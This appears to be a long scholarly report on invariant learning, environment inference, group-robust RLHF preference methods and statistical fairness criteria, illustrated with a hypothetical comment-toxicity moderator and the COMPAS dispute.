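Here $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ stands for the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. A model that uses every feature does better in the test than one that uses only $x$ if $s$ is still 1, and worse if $s$ changes to −1. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the squared error is $1 + s^2\lVert b\rVert^2$ for the causal model and $1 + (1-s)^2\lVert b\rVert^2$ for the full one, so the full model is better whenever $s$ is above one half. Leaving out the other features therefore reduces the error only if they lose more than half of their link with the outcome. Nothing in the 16 tasks suggests that real links weaken that much between American regions or hospitals.

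Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, blame hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the features and the outcome and that vary between environments. For example, the strength of the local economy might affect both working hours and income. If no column records it, a feature such as rent can help a model estimate it, even though rent doesn't cause income and, in this example, isn't caused by it. Using more features then makes the model's predictions more stable. The table gives the percentage accuracy in new environments that Reddy and colleagues report for Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features.

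| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method did better with the arguably causal features or with all the features than with the causal features alone, but using all the features was not always better than using the arguably causal ones. IRM and V-REx came last. With all the features, they reached only 71.2% and 59.7% in the familiar environments, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary network, so their main problem was a poor fit to the training data.

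Both replies explain why the causal models did worse, but neither gives an example of a real dataset of this kind on which they do better. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) uses six of the same datasets to test a method designed to find causal features. It too describes a trade-off between understanding an outcome and predicting it.

For value-laden prediction, how features are classified matters as much as accuracy. Race is classified as a cause of income because discrimination and its history affect what people earn. A lender that restricted its model to causes, hoping to use only relevant facts, would keep race and discard many other features. IRM might discard race, but only because the link between race and income varies between regions.

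### Preferences between answers

Preference data raise a different problem, because two people can disagree about which answer is better without either having made a mistake. Developers commonly adjust a language model so that its answers earn high scores, or rewards, from a reward model, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The reward model usually assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

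$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model averages the preferences of different groups. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the longer of two answers 90% of the time, and the other 20% prefer it 20% of the time. Together they choose the longer answer $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$ of the time. The reward model then scores the longer answer 1.15 higher, and the language model learns to write long answers for everyone. A reward model trained only on the smaller group would score the shorter answer 1.39 higher.

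Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the mismatch between the pooled reward model and a group's own cannot be smaller than

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta)}{4D}$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the annotators and $D$ limits the size of the features. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. The factor $1-\eta$ is 0.8 for the smaller group in the example and 0.2 for the larger one. More data from the same annotators would not reduce this bound.

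Chakraborty and colleagues instead learn a separate reward model for each group, then train the language model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group, as group DRO minimizes the highest group risk. An algorithm sorts the annotations into groups by how well each reward model explains them, so the annotators don't need group labels. In an experiment on film reviews, the researchers constructed a majority that preferred positive reviews, mostly regardless of length, and a minority that preferred short reviews, mostly regardless of sentiment. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that did not meet the minority's preference for brevity.

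Those two preferences are compatible, since a short positive review satisfies both groups. When preferences conflict, which group is worst off depends on how we compare one group's dissatisfaction with another's, and the data don't determine that. Adding the same number to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices but changes how well off the group appears. In the example with long and short answers, we can ignore the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. If each group's less preferred answer has a reward of zero, the max-min solution then gives the longer answer 39% of the time. If each group's two rewards average zero instead, it gives the longer answer 50% of the time.

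The method also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. It proposes combining the preferences after training instead.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models. They start from direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, and minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss. Since this loss depends only on differences in reward, the zero-point problem does not arise. The model also receives the group's name as part of the question, so it can answer two groups differently, which a moderator that applies one rule to everybody could not do.

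Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on international opinion surveys with Gemma-2B, a small language model. They chose Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan as the groups. Over five runs, the method had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country than the ordinary method, and its losses differed less between countries. The researchers expect no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and similarly hard to learn.

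The experiment shows little about disagreement within countries. For each question and country, the most popular answer was treated as preferred and a randomly chosen other answer as rejected. An answer that 51% of Nigerians gave therefore produced the same kind of training example as one that 95% gave. Nigerians who disagreed with the majority had no influence, so the method only protects each country's majority from the majorities of other countries. The model was also already worse at predicting answers from two of the countries before this stage of training, so part of the improvement may come from filling that gap.

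Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, apply the idea behind V-REx to the second stage of RLHF. They train a language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty on the variance of the rewards between two groups of answers. A classifier, rather than a person, defines the groups, and it keeps redividing the answers during training to make this variance as large as possible, an approach they adapt from Creager and colleagues. This produces an easy group, on which rewards rise quickly, and a difficult one. They also let the model move further from its starting point on the difficult answers.

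Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. Human judges compared its answers with those of a model trained with standard RLHF. On questions that tested helpfulness, the judges preferred the new model in 28.5% of cases and the standard one in 10.8%, and called the rest ties. On questions that invited harmful answers, the figures were 38.7% and 25.8%. The researchers also removed each part of the method in turn and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The table gives the share of comparisons won against standard RLHF minus the share lost, in percentage points.

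| Version | Harmful questions | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Without the variance penalty | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Without the extra freedom on difficult answers | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the variance penalty, which makes this one of the better results for an invariance method on value-laden data. But the rewards come from a single reward model trained on everybody's choices. If that model has learned to reward longer answers, because 76% of the choices favoured them, the penalty evens out the language model's reward across easy and difficult questions. The training never treats people who prefer short answers as a group, so the penalty cannot help them.

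## Whether environments can be inferred without a value judgement

Zheng and colleagues let a classifier divide answers into groups, so nobody had to decide which people or topics the groups should represent. If an algorithm could find a good partition of any dataset, the company with the comment moderator would not have to choose whether to divide its data by forum or by year, and might avoid the moral choice that comes with the partition.

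There are also practical reasons to infer environments. Companies often lack environment labels or cannot legally collect the ones they need, such as people's race. People who divide data by hand may also miss the patterns that mislead a neural network, because those patterns can be imperceptible to humans.

### Splitting the data where a reference model fails

Creager and colleagues call their method *environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL). It has three steps:

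1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and search for the split into two environments on which it violates invariance the most.
3. Train a new model from scratch on those environments, with IRM or group DRO.

The second step turns IRM around. IRM keeps the environments fixed and changes the model to make the penalty small, whereas EIIL keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to make the penalty large. Each of the $N$ examples has an adjustable probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the risk in that environment becomes a weighted sum:

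$$\tilde R_e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

The algorithm adjusts the probabilities to maximize the IRMv1 penalty computed from these risks. It then samples each example's environment from that example's final probabilities.

Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST uses only colour, as a model trained with ERM nearly does. The split that violates invariance the most puts every image whose colour matches its label in one environment and all the others in the second, so colour always predicts the label correctly in the first and never in the second. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, because whether the colour matches does not depend on the shape. The share of red images with a given label differs by 10 percentage points between the environments that Arjovsky and colleagues supplied and by 100 between the inferred ones, so IRM penalises reliance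 on colour much more heavily with the inferred environments.

Creager and colleagues prove that, for binary features and labels, if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, then splitting the data by whether that feature agrees with the label violates invariance as much as any split can. But to get such a reference model, either someone must already know the spurious feature, or ordinary training must happen to produce a model that uses nothing else.

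Other splits can violate invariance just as much. For any reference model, one such split puts all the toxic comments in one environment and all the civil ones in the other. IRM can't use this split because no representation, even one that ignores its input, satisfies IRM's condition when the two environments have opposite labels.

### Results with inferred environments

The table gives accuracy in percent. EIIL used IRM as its final step on Colored MNIST and the income data, and group DRO on the other two datasets.

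| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Given environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (group DRO) |
| Civil Comments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (group DRO) |
| Altered income data, test accuracy | 31.1 | 78.8 | not tested |

EIIL did about as well as IRM on Colored MNIST without environment labels, and recovered most of group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds.

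The income data are American census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Creager and colleagues resampled the records so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women in the training data earned more than that, and reversed these figures in the test data. They define four subgroups by race and sex, but in the resampled data the rates depend only on sex. They tuned each method using up to 20 evaluations on the test data, and acknowledge that a real developer could not do this.

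In a follow-up experiment on the same data, EIIL scored 79.8%, and IRM with randomly chosen environments scored 17.6%. Training on the inferred environments without the invariance penalty scored 69.2%, so much of the benefit came from weighting both environments equally, which makes each example in the smaller one count for more.

In the original census data, 31% of non-Black men and 11% of non-Black women in the training set earned more than $50,000, and the figures in the test set were almost the same. The correlation between sex and income is stable, so it isn't spurious in the sense of being unlikely to last. Creager and colleagues give a moral reason for ignoring it, writing that such correlations "should be considered 'spurious' to mitigate unequal treatment across groups." They had decided that sex should not count, and they built a test that penalized models for using it. EIIL found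 a split that served the purpose they had chosen.

On Civil Comments, EIIL split the data into toxic and civil comments and did not discover any hidden environments. Creager and colleagues tried several reference models and kept the one that led to the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. That model gave every comment the same prediction. For this dataset they used a faster version of EIIL that separates the reference model's errors from its correct predictions, so the constant prediction produced a split by label. The 67.0% in the table is the result of group DRO with the label as the group.

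### When the reference model relies on the right feature

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the pooled training labels more often than shape does (85% versus 75%) only because Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels. Creager and colleagues varied that fraction. When they flipped more than 20% of the labels, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed.

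EIIL fails when 5% of the labels are flipped because ordinary training already learns to rely on shape, which predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. With that model as its reference, EIIL chooses the split that most violates invariance, which separates the images whose shape matches the label from those whose shape doesn't. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in both resulting environments, so IRM keeps colour and drops shape. When Creager and colleagues supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

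The same thing could happen to the moderator. Suppose half of the comments are toxic, the presence of an insult matches the annotators' label 95% of the time, a mention of an identity matches it 85% of the time, and the errors of the two are independent. A reference model that relied on insults would be a fairly good moderator. EIIL would use this model to produce a moderator that removed every comment mentioning an identity and ignored insults.

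The company would therefore have to know that its reference model was wrong in a way that produces useful environments. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model after one pass through the data, because longer training gave worse environments. They suggest choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data that show the kind of shift expected in use. Someone would then have to decide which shift those data should show and assemble them.

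### Two explanations of the same data

A better algorithm cannot remove this problem entirely. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that examples and labels alone never determine which features are invariant. The paper treats the direct causes of the label as the invariant features. Its counterexample uses a binary label and two features, which we again call shape and colour. The table gives each category's share of the pooled data.

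| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape matches the label** | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| **Shape does not match** | 21.25% | 3.75% |

These data could have come from two environments, with shape right 75% of the time in both and colour right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Shape would then be the invariant feature. They could equally have come from two environments with colour right 85% of the time in both and shape right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, which would make colour the invariant feature. Both mixtures give exactly the percentages in the table.

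Colored MNIST already fits the first case, so Lin and colleagues built a variant of it for the second. They tested each method on both datasets, in a new environment where the spurious feature predicted the correct label only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

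IRM did well on both datasets because it was given labels for where each image came from. ERM and EIIL each did well on one dataset and badly on the other. Lin and colleagues prove that for any distribution of this kind, another process could have produced the same data with different invariant features. The same problem arises with the comments divided by forum and year, since an algorithm given neither label has no basis for dropping identity mentions rather than length.

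Dividing the data at random isn't a neutral alternative either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers a model in which environments differ only in how the spurious features depend on the label. If they do not differ this way, the invariance objective cannot single out the invariant features, however much data there is. Random environments lack this difference, which is consistent with IRM's score of 17.6% when it used them on the income data.

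### Adding information about each example

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise. The developer supplies some extra information about each example, such as its date or location, and the algorithm searches for the most revealing partition based on that information. They prove that the method can identify the invariant features under two main conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, the extra information must reveal nothing more about the label.
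- For every spurious feature, the extra information must allow some split on which the feature's link with the label varies.

EIIL can violate the first condition, because it chooses an environment for each example separately and can use the label to do so.

The choice of extra information strongly affects the result. In one experiment, the model had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. With one additional attribute, such as youth or blond hair, the method's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given the person's gender, reached 75.0%. In another experiment, on satellite data, location worked better than climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate violates the first condition because it directly helps to predict the type of land cover.

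The moderator's forum might also violate the condition. If mockery is acceptable on the boxing forum but toxic on the one for bereaved parents, knowing the forum helps predict the label even when the text is known. The company cannot check the condition without first deciding which features are invariant, which is what it wanted the algorithm to find out. Lin and colleagues accept that choosing the extra information takes prior knowledge, and they ask researchers to be more explicit about these assumptions.

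### Cross-risk minimization

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, criticize EIIL and similar methods for a different reason. These methods need a reference model that has learned only the shortcut, so the developer must limit its training precisely. To find the right limit, developers use validation data that people have already divided into groups, which defeats the purpose of inferring the groups. Without such data, EIIL's worst-group accuracy falls from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA, where ERM reaches 54.3%.

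Their alternative, *cross-risk minimization* (XRM), trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. Every training example is then new to one of the two. During training, the algorithm compares each label with the prediction of the network that has not trained on that example. It replaces the label with that prediction with a probability that depends on the network's confidence $p$. With two classes the probability is

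$$2p - 1$$

so a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time, and one made with 50% confidence never does. A network that has begun to rely on a shortcut will be confidently wrong about the exceptions. Changing their labels removes the evidence against the shortcut, and both networks come to rely on it more. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". They choose the settings that produce the most changed labels, which requires no group labels.

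After training, XRM puts an example in one environment if either network gets its original label wrong, and in the other if both get it right. For group DRO, each combination of label and environment is a group.

On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and Civil Comments, group DRO averaged 80.4% accuracy on the worst group with XRM's environments and 80.5% with human group labels. ERM without group labels averaged 63.9%. A second version of *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2024) reports 79.4% with XRM's environments and 81.4% with human labels, so XRM comes close to human labels in both versions. XRM also divides the validation data into environments, so developers can tune the final model without human group labels.

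The results for Civil Comments alone are less favourable. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, from the first version.

| Method | Source of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 67.2 |
| ERM | People, for validation only | 74.0 |
| Group DRO | The labels (toxic and civil) | 66.6 |
| Group DRO | XRM | 72.2 |
| Group DRO | People | 73.8 |

EIIL's inferred split, toxic versus civil comments, did not improve on ERM here. The best result came from ordinary training with human-labelled groups in the validation data, and XRM came close without those labels. But Pezeshki and colleagues evaluated every method on groups that people had defined. Someone had already decided that a moderator should be judged by how it treats comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people rather than football clubs.

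### Treating whatever a network learns first as a shortcut

XRM assumes that the easiest feature to learn is the one to ignore. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on four versions of Colored MNIST, one for each combination of which feature was invariant (shape or colour) and which better predicted the label in training. Networks learn colour more easily than shape. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

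| Invariant feature | Better predictor in training | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Shape | Shape | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Colour | Shape | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| Colour | Colour | 85 | 57 | 85 |

XRM avoids EIIL's failure in the second row, where shape is both the invariant feature and the better predictor. It fails in the last two rows, where the easy feature is the right one. The pooled training data are indistinguishable between the first and fourth rows, and between the second and third. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that nobody could tell from the training data alone whether to use ERM or XRM. They recommend XRM for problems where "we would like our learning machine to ignore the fastest-to-learn feature."

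*ProME* (2026) still makes this assumption, which it calls a "shortcut-first hypothesis". After a period of ordinary training, the method measures how strongly each example's representation supports its label and splits the data at the median. It then trains on the two halves with both the IRMv1 and REx penalties. The median split avoids having to guess how many examples contradict the shortcut, but those examples can end up as a small share of the low-scoring half. If 5% of all examples contradict the shortcut, they make up at most 10% of that half, so the shortcut still works for at least 90% of it.

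The assumption that easily learned features are irrelevant is reasonable for photographs of birds, because backgrounds are often easier to recognize than species and have no bearing on the answer. In toxicity detection, crude insults are probably among the easiest things to learn, and veiled contempt is harder. A model that relied less on crude words might catch more of the contempt, but it would also tend to give less weight to direct insults, which most people think should count. How quickly a network learns a feature depends on the network and the data, and has no evident connection to whether the feature matters morally.

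Disagreement between annotators causes a further problem. XRM treats a confident mistake on an unfamiliar example as a sign that the example belongs to a neglected group. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that CrossSplit, a method for training on unreliable labels, uses much the same signal to find wrong labels. Suppose most annotators rate dismissive remarks about disabled people as civil, but the few who rated one particular remark called it toxic. The networks will probably predict "civil" for that remark with confidence. XRM would put the remark in the environment of exceptions, where group DRO may give it more weight, while a method for unreliable labels would discount it. It is a moral question whether those few annotators noticed something the others missed or made a mistake, and the networks' errors look the same in both cases.

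### Inspecting an inferred partition

People can still learn something new from inferred environments. Creager and colleagues found that their method put most of the birds on unusual backgrounds in the same environment, and they suggest using it to discover where a model performs badly. Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs without environment labels. XRM's two networks did well on planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes, but made mistakes on less typical pictures. In both cases, nobody had to name the background as a possible shortcut beforehand.

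Before training on an inferred partition, the company could read a sample of the comments from each environment. If the exceptions are mostly civil remarks that mention a religion, it has found a fault worth correcting. If they are mostly insults that annotators overlooked, it should correct the labels. If it trained on the partition without reading the comments, it would apply the same remedy in both cases. Creager and colleagues warn that a new algorithm may not be able to undo unfairness that comes from how people defined the task or collected the data.

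## Which fairness standard each objective enforces

Suppose the company divides its comments into two environments, those about Black people and all others. It still has to choose a training objective, and IRM, REx and group DRO each enforce a different fairness standard across the two groups. When environments are groups of people, or of comments about people, choosing the objective is therefore a second moral choice, after the choice of environments.

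Creager and colleagues give a table that matches methods for handling distribution shift with fairness criteria. Methods in both fields compute a chosen statistic for each part of the data, then equalize or optimize it. The table below follows theirs but uses this report's names for the standards.

| Method | What it asks of the groups | Fairness standard |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | The same average label at each value of the representation | Sufficiency |
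| REx | The same average loss | Equal risk |
| Group DRO | The lowest achievable loss for the group with the highest loss | Maximin |
| Methods that match predictions given the true label | The same average prediction for each true label | Equalized odds |

### How the pairings follow

IRM requires $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h, e]$ to be the same in every environment $e$. Let the representation be a single toxicity score $S$, let $Y$ be 1 for toxic and 0 for civil, and let the environments be groups $g$ and $g'$. The average of $Y$ is then the probability that a comment is toxic, and the condition becomes

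$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, g) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, g')$$

which is sufficiency. Full IRM guarantees slightly more. Under squared error or cross-entropy, a classifier that is optimal in every group outputs the average label itself, so 70% of the comments scored 0.7 are toxic in each group. Philosophers call this *calibration within groups*. IRMv1 guarantees less. Creager and colleagues write that its penalty minimizes the sufficiency gap when the representation is a single number, but Kamath and colleagues' example shows that a zero penalty can leave a gap.

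With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, REx equalizes overall error rates. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) includes this among eleven proposed criteria. With a loss such as squared error, REx equalizes the average distance between score and truth. Hedden knew of nobody who had defended this as a fairness criterion, although Creager and colleagues list a 2019 fairness method that equalizes risk in much the same way.

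Group DRO minimizes the highest risk across groups. If the negative of a group's risk measures how well the model serves that group, this is equivalent to maximizing the lowest level of service, hence the name *maximin*.

Equalized odds requires $\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid Y = y, g]$ to be the same in every group for each true label $y$, where $\hat Y$ is 1 if the moderator flags the comment. Groups must therefore have equal false positive rates on civil comments and equal false negative rates on toxic ones. None of the three main objectives enforces this. But MRI, Huh and Baidya's repair to IRM, requires the average output for a given label to be the same across environments, so a developer who adopts it for technical reasons also replaces sufficiency with a condition close to equalized odds.

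Each objective enforces its paired fairness standard between groups only if the environments are those groups. Adragna and colleagues evaluated IRM by its equalized-odds gap between identities, but their environments differed in how strongly identity predicted toxicity, so the objective did not require either standard to hold between identities. Creager and colleagues cite a proof that, for convex losses, even ordinary training (ERM) tends towards sufficiency without any added constraint.

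### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why a developer usually cannot satisfy all of these standards. Her result uses four quantities for each group:

- $p$, the *base rate*, is the share of the group's comments that are toxic.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flagged comments that are toxic.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of toxic comments that the moderator misses.
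- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of civil comments that it flags.

The moderator correctly flags a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group's comments. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of all comments that are civil but flagged, and dividing by the share that are civil, $1-p$, gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

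If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless every flag is correct or the moderator flags no toxic comments.

In Civil Comments, $p$ is about 0.28 for comments about Black people. The overall rate of 0.11 can stand in for a second group. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups. Of 1,000 comments about Black people, the moderator flags 196 of the 280 toxic ones and 84 of the 720 civil ones, a false positive rate of 11.7%. Of 1,000 comments in the second group, it flags 77 of the 110 toxic ones and 33 of the 890 civil ones, a false positive rate of 3.7%. A civil comment about Black people is therefore about three times as likely to be flagged as one in the second group.

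The company could cut the first group's false positive rate to 3.7% and keep PPV at 0.7, but the moderator would then miss 78% of the toxic comments about Black people.

This example satisfies *predictive parity*, because flagged comments are equally likely to be toxic in both groups. For a yes-or-no flag, sufficiency also requires this of unflagged comments. The example fails that requirement, because 11.7% of unflagged comments are toxic in one group and 3.7% in the other. If 70% of flagged comments and 5% of unflagged ones were toxic in each group, sufficiency would hold, but both error rates would still differ between groups. The moderator would flag 14.7% of civil comments about Black people and 3.1% of other civil comments, and would miss 11.5% of toxic comments about Black people and 41.3% of other toxic comments.

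Chouldechova was explaining a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap.

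The standards also conflict over risk. Suppose the company cannot improve how the moderator handles comments about Black people, but can choose how it treats the second group. The table gives three options, in percent.

| Comments | FPR | FNR | PPV | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About Black people, under every option | 11.7 | 30 | 70 | 16.8 |
| Second group, equal predictive value | 3.7 | 30 | 70 | 6.6 |
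| Second group, equal error rates | 11.7 | 30 | 43 | 13.7 |
| Second group, equal risk | 15.2 | 30 | 36 | 16.8 |

Group DRO has no preference among the three, because the highest risk is 16.8% in each.

### Calibration against equal error rates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. In comment moderation, if comments with the same score count as alike, fairness requires them to be equally likely to be toxic. If comments that are actually civil count as alike, fairness requires them to have the same chance of staying up.

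The argument for calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence whichever group a comment belongs to. If a flag were right 70% of the time for one group and 43% for the other, a human reviewer who knew this would have reason to trust the flag less for the second group.

Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the eleven criteria that might be necessary for fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each carrying a coin with a known chance of heads, and an algorithm that uses that chance as its score and predicts heads if it is above one half. No one could predict better, and the algorithm doesn't use the room as an input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the coins in room 1 have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while in room 2 the chances are 60% and 40%. The base rate is 50% in both rooms. Yet the false positive, false negative and overall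 error rates are all 10% in room 1 and 40% in room 2, and PPV is 90% in room 1 and 60% in room 2. If this algorithm is fair, fairness cannot require equalized odds, predictive parity or equal risk. V-REx could equalize the risks only by predicting worse in room 1. Hedden allows that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness.

According to a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the other criteria are not always necessary, but the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. One important difference is that a coin's bias is all anyone could know about the next toss, whereas a toxicity score depends on which features the company collected and whom it hired to label the data. A higher error rate for one group may result from those choices.

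A calibrated model can also make terrible decisions. A moderator that scored every comment about Black people 0.28 and every other comment 0.11 would be perfectly calibrated within both groups. If it removed everything above 0.2, it would remove all discussion of Black people. Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people don't usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

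A further objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hu (2025), is that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 70% of the comments about Black people that score 0.7 are toxic. A third of these comments are in African American English, and only 50% of those are toxic, compared with 80% of the rest. The score is calibrated for the group as a whole but overstates how likely comments in the dialect are to be toxic. Whether a score "means the same" for everyone thus depends on how the groups are drawn, and only a perfectly accurate predictor would be calibrated for every possible group.

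Requiring equal error rates addresses a complaint that calibration does not resolve. Someone who writes a civil comment about Black people faces three times the usual risk of removal because other people write toxic comments on the same subject. But a group's false positive rate also depends on which other comments are in the group. If people posted another 720 plainly harmless comments about Black people and the moderator left them all up, the rate would fall from 11.7% to 5.8%, but the 84 people whose civil comments it had flagged would be no better off.

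Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) spell out the moral assumptions behind these standards in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same true label deserve the same treatment. Predictive value parity, their term for a condition close to sufficiency, assumes that the prediction reflects what a person deserves. Equal accuracy assumes that everyone is equally entitled to an accurate prediction, whatever their true label.

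The first assumption is doubtful when the "true" label is an annotator's opinion. Suppose 80 of the 280 comments that annotators labeled toxic are actually civil, and the moderator flags 70% of them, the same rate as for the other 200. It then flags 140 of 800 civil comments, or 17.5% instead of the recorded 11.7%. Checking calibration against the same labels would not reveal this error either.

Some philosophers look for a compromise. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition weaker than calibration that can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King (2025) ask whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group, and treat differing ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. Under the equal-predictive-value option, the ratio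 of the counts is 1 in both groups (84 to 84 and 33 to 33), but the ratio of the rates is 0.39 in one group and 0.12 in the other. The result of this test therefore depends on whether one compares counts or rates.

### Equal risk and levelling down

The last option in the table equalizes the two groups' error rates at 16.8% by wrongly flagging 135 civil comments in the second group instead of 33, which does nothing for people who write about Black people. V-REx would select this option over the other two once $\beta$ exceeded about 128. The choice is like the earlier one between predictors B and C, where equality made every group worse off.

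Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and many regard it as a decisive objection to valuing equality alone. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that fairness research has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default", because its usual measures record only the gaps between groups. They object to losses that do not help anyone else. In cancer screening, a method can equalize detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well. The same objection applies to equalized odds, since the second group's results also get worse in the third row of the table and no one benefits.

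An egalitarian can reply that unequal accuracy is itself an injury. A group that gets visibly worse service may reasonably think that the company values it less. Mittelstadt and colleagues take such relational harms seriously, but they think levelling down adds to these harms by stigmatizing groups and undermining solidarity, and that it can rarely be justified in practice. They recommend *minimum rate constraints*, which set a minimum level of performance for every group. If the company required a false positive rate of at most 12% and a false negative rate of at most 30%, the equal-predictive-value option would pass without harming the second group. Someone would still have to justify the 12%, but people can dispute it because it is explicit.

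### Whether group DRO applies Rawls's difference principle

Group DRO never prefers a predictor that raises every group's risk, so it avoids the most serious part of the levelling-down objection. It also seems to have roots in political philosophy. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes its worst-case method as a "direct instantiation" of John Rawls's theory of justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource to distribute. Rawls's *difference principle* permits inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

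Hashimoto and colleagues also borrow his argument that such an arrangement is stable because the worst-off have reason to support it. In their simulation, two groups begin with 1,000 users each and equally accurate predictions, and users leave in proportion to the errors they experience. Under ERM, a chance difference in accuracy starts the same cycle as with the voice assistant that handled some accents badly, and after 500 rounds one group has almost disappeared from the data. Their method prevents this without data on who belongs to which group. It minimizes the worst risk over all distributions within a certain distance of the data. To set that distance, the developer must decide how small a group to protect. For a group with a share $\alpha$ of the users, their bound uses a distance of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 16 for a fifth of the users and 81 for a tenth.

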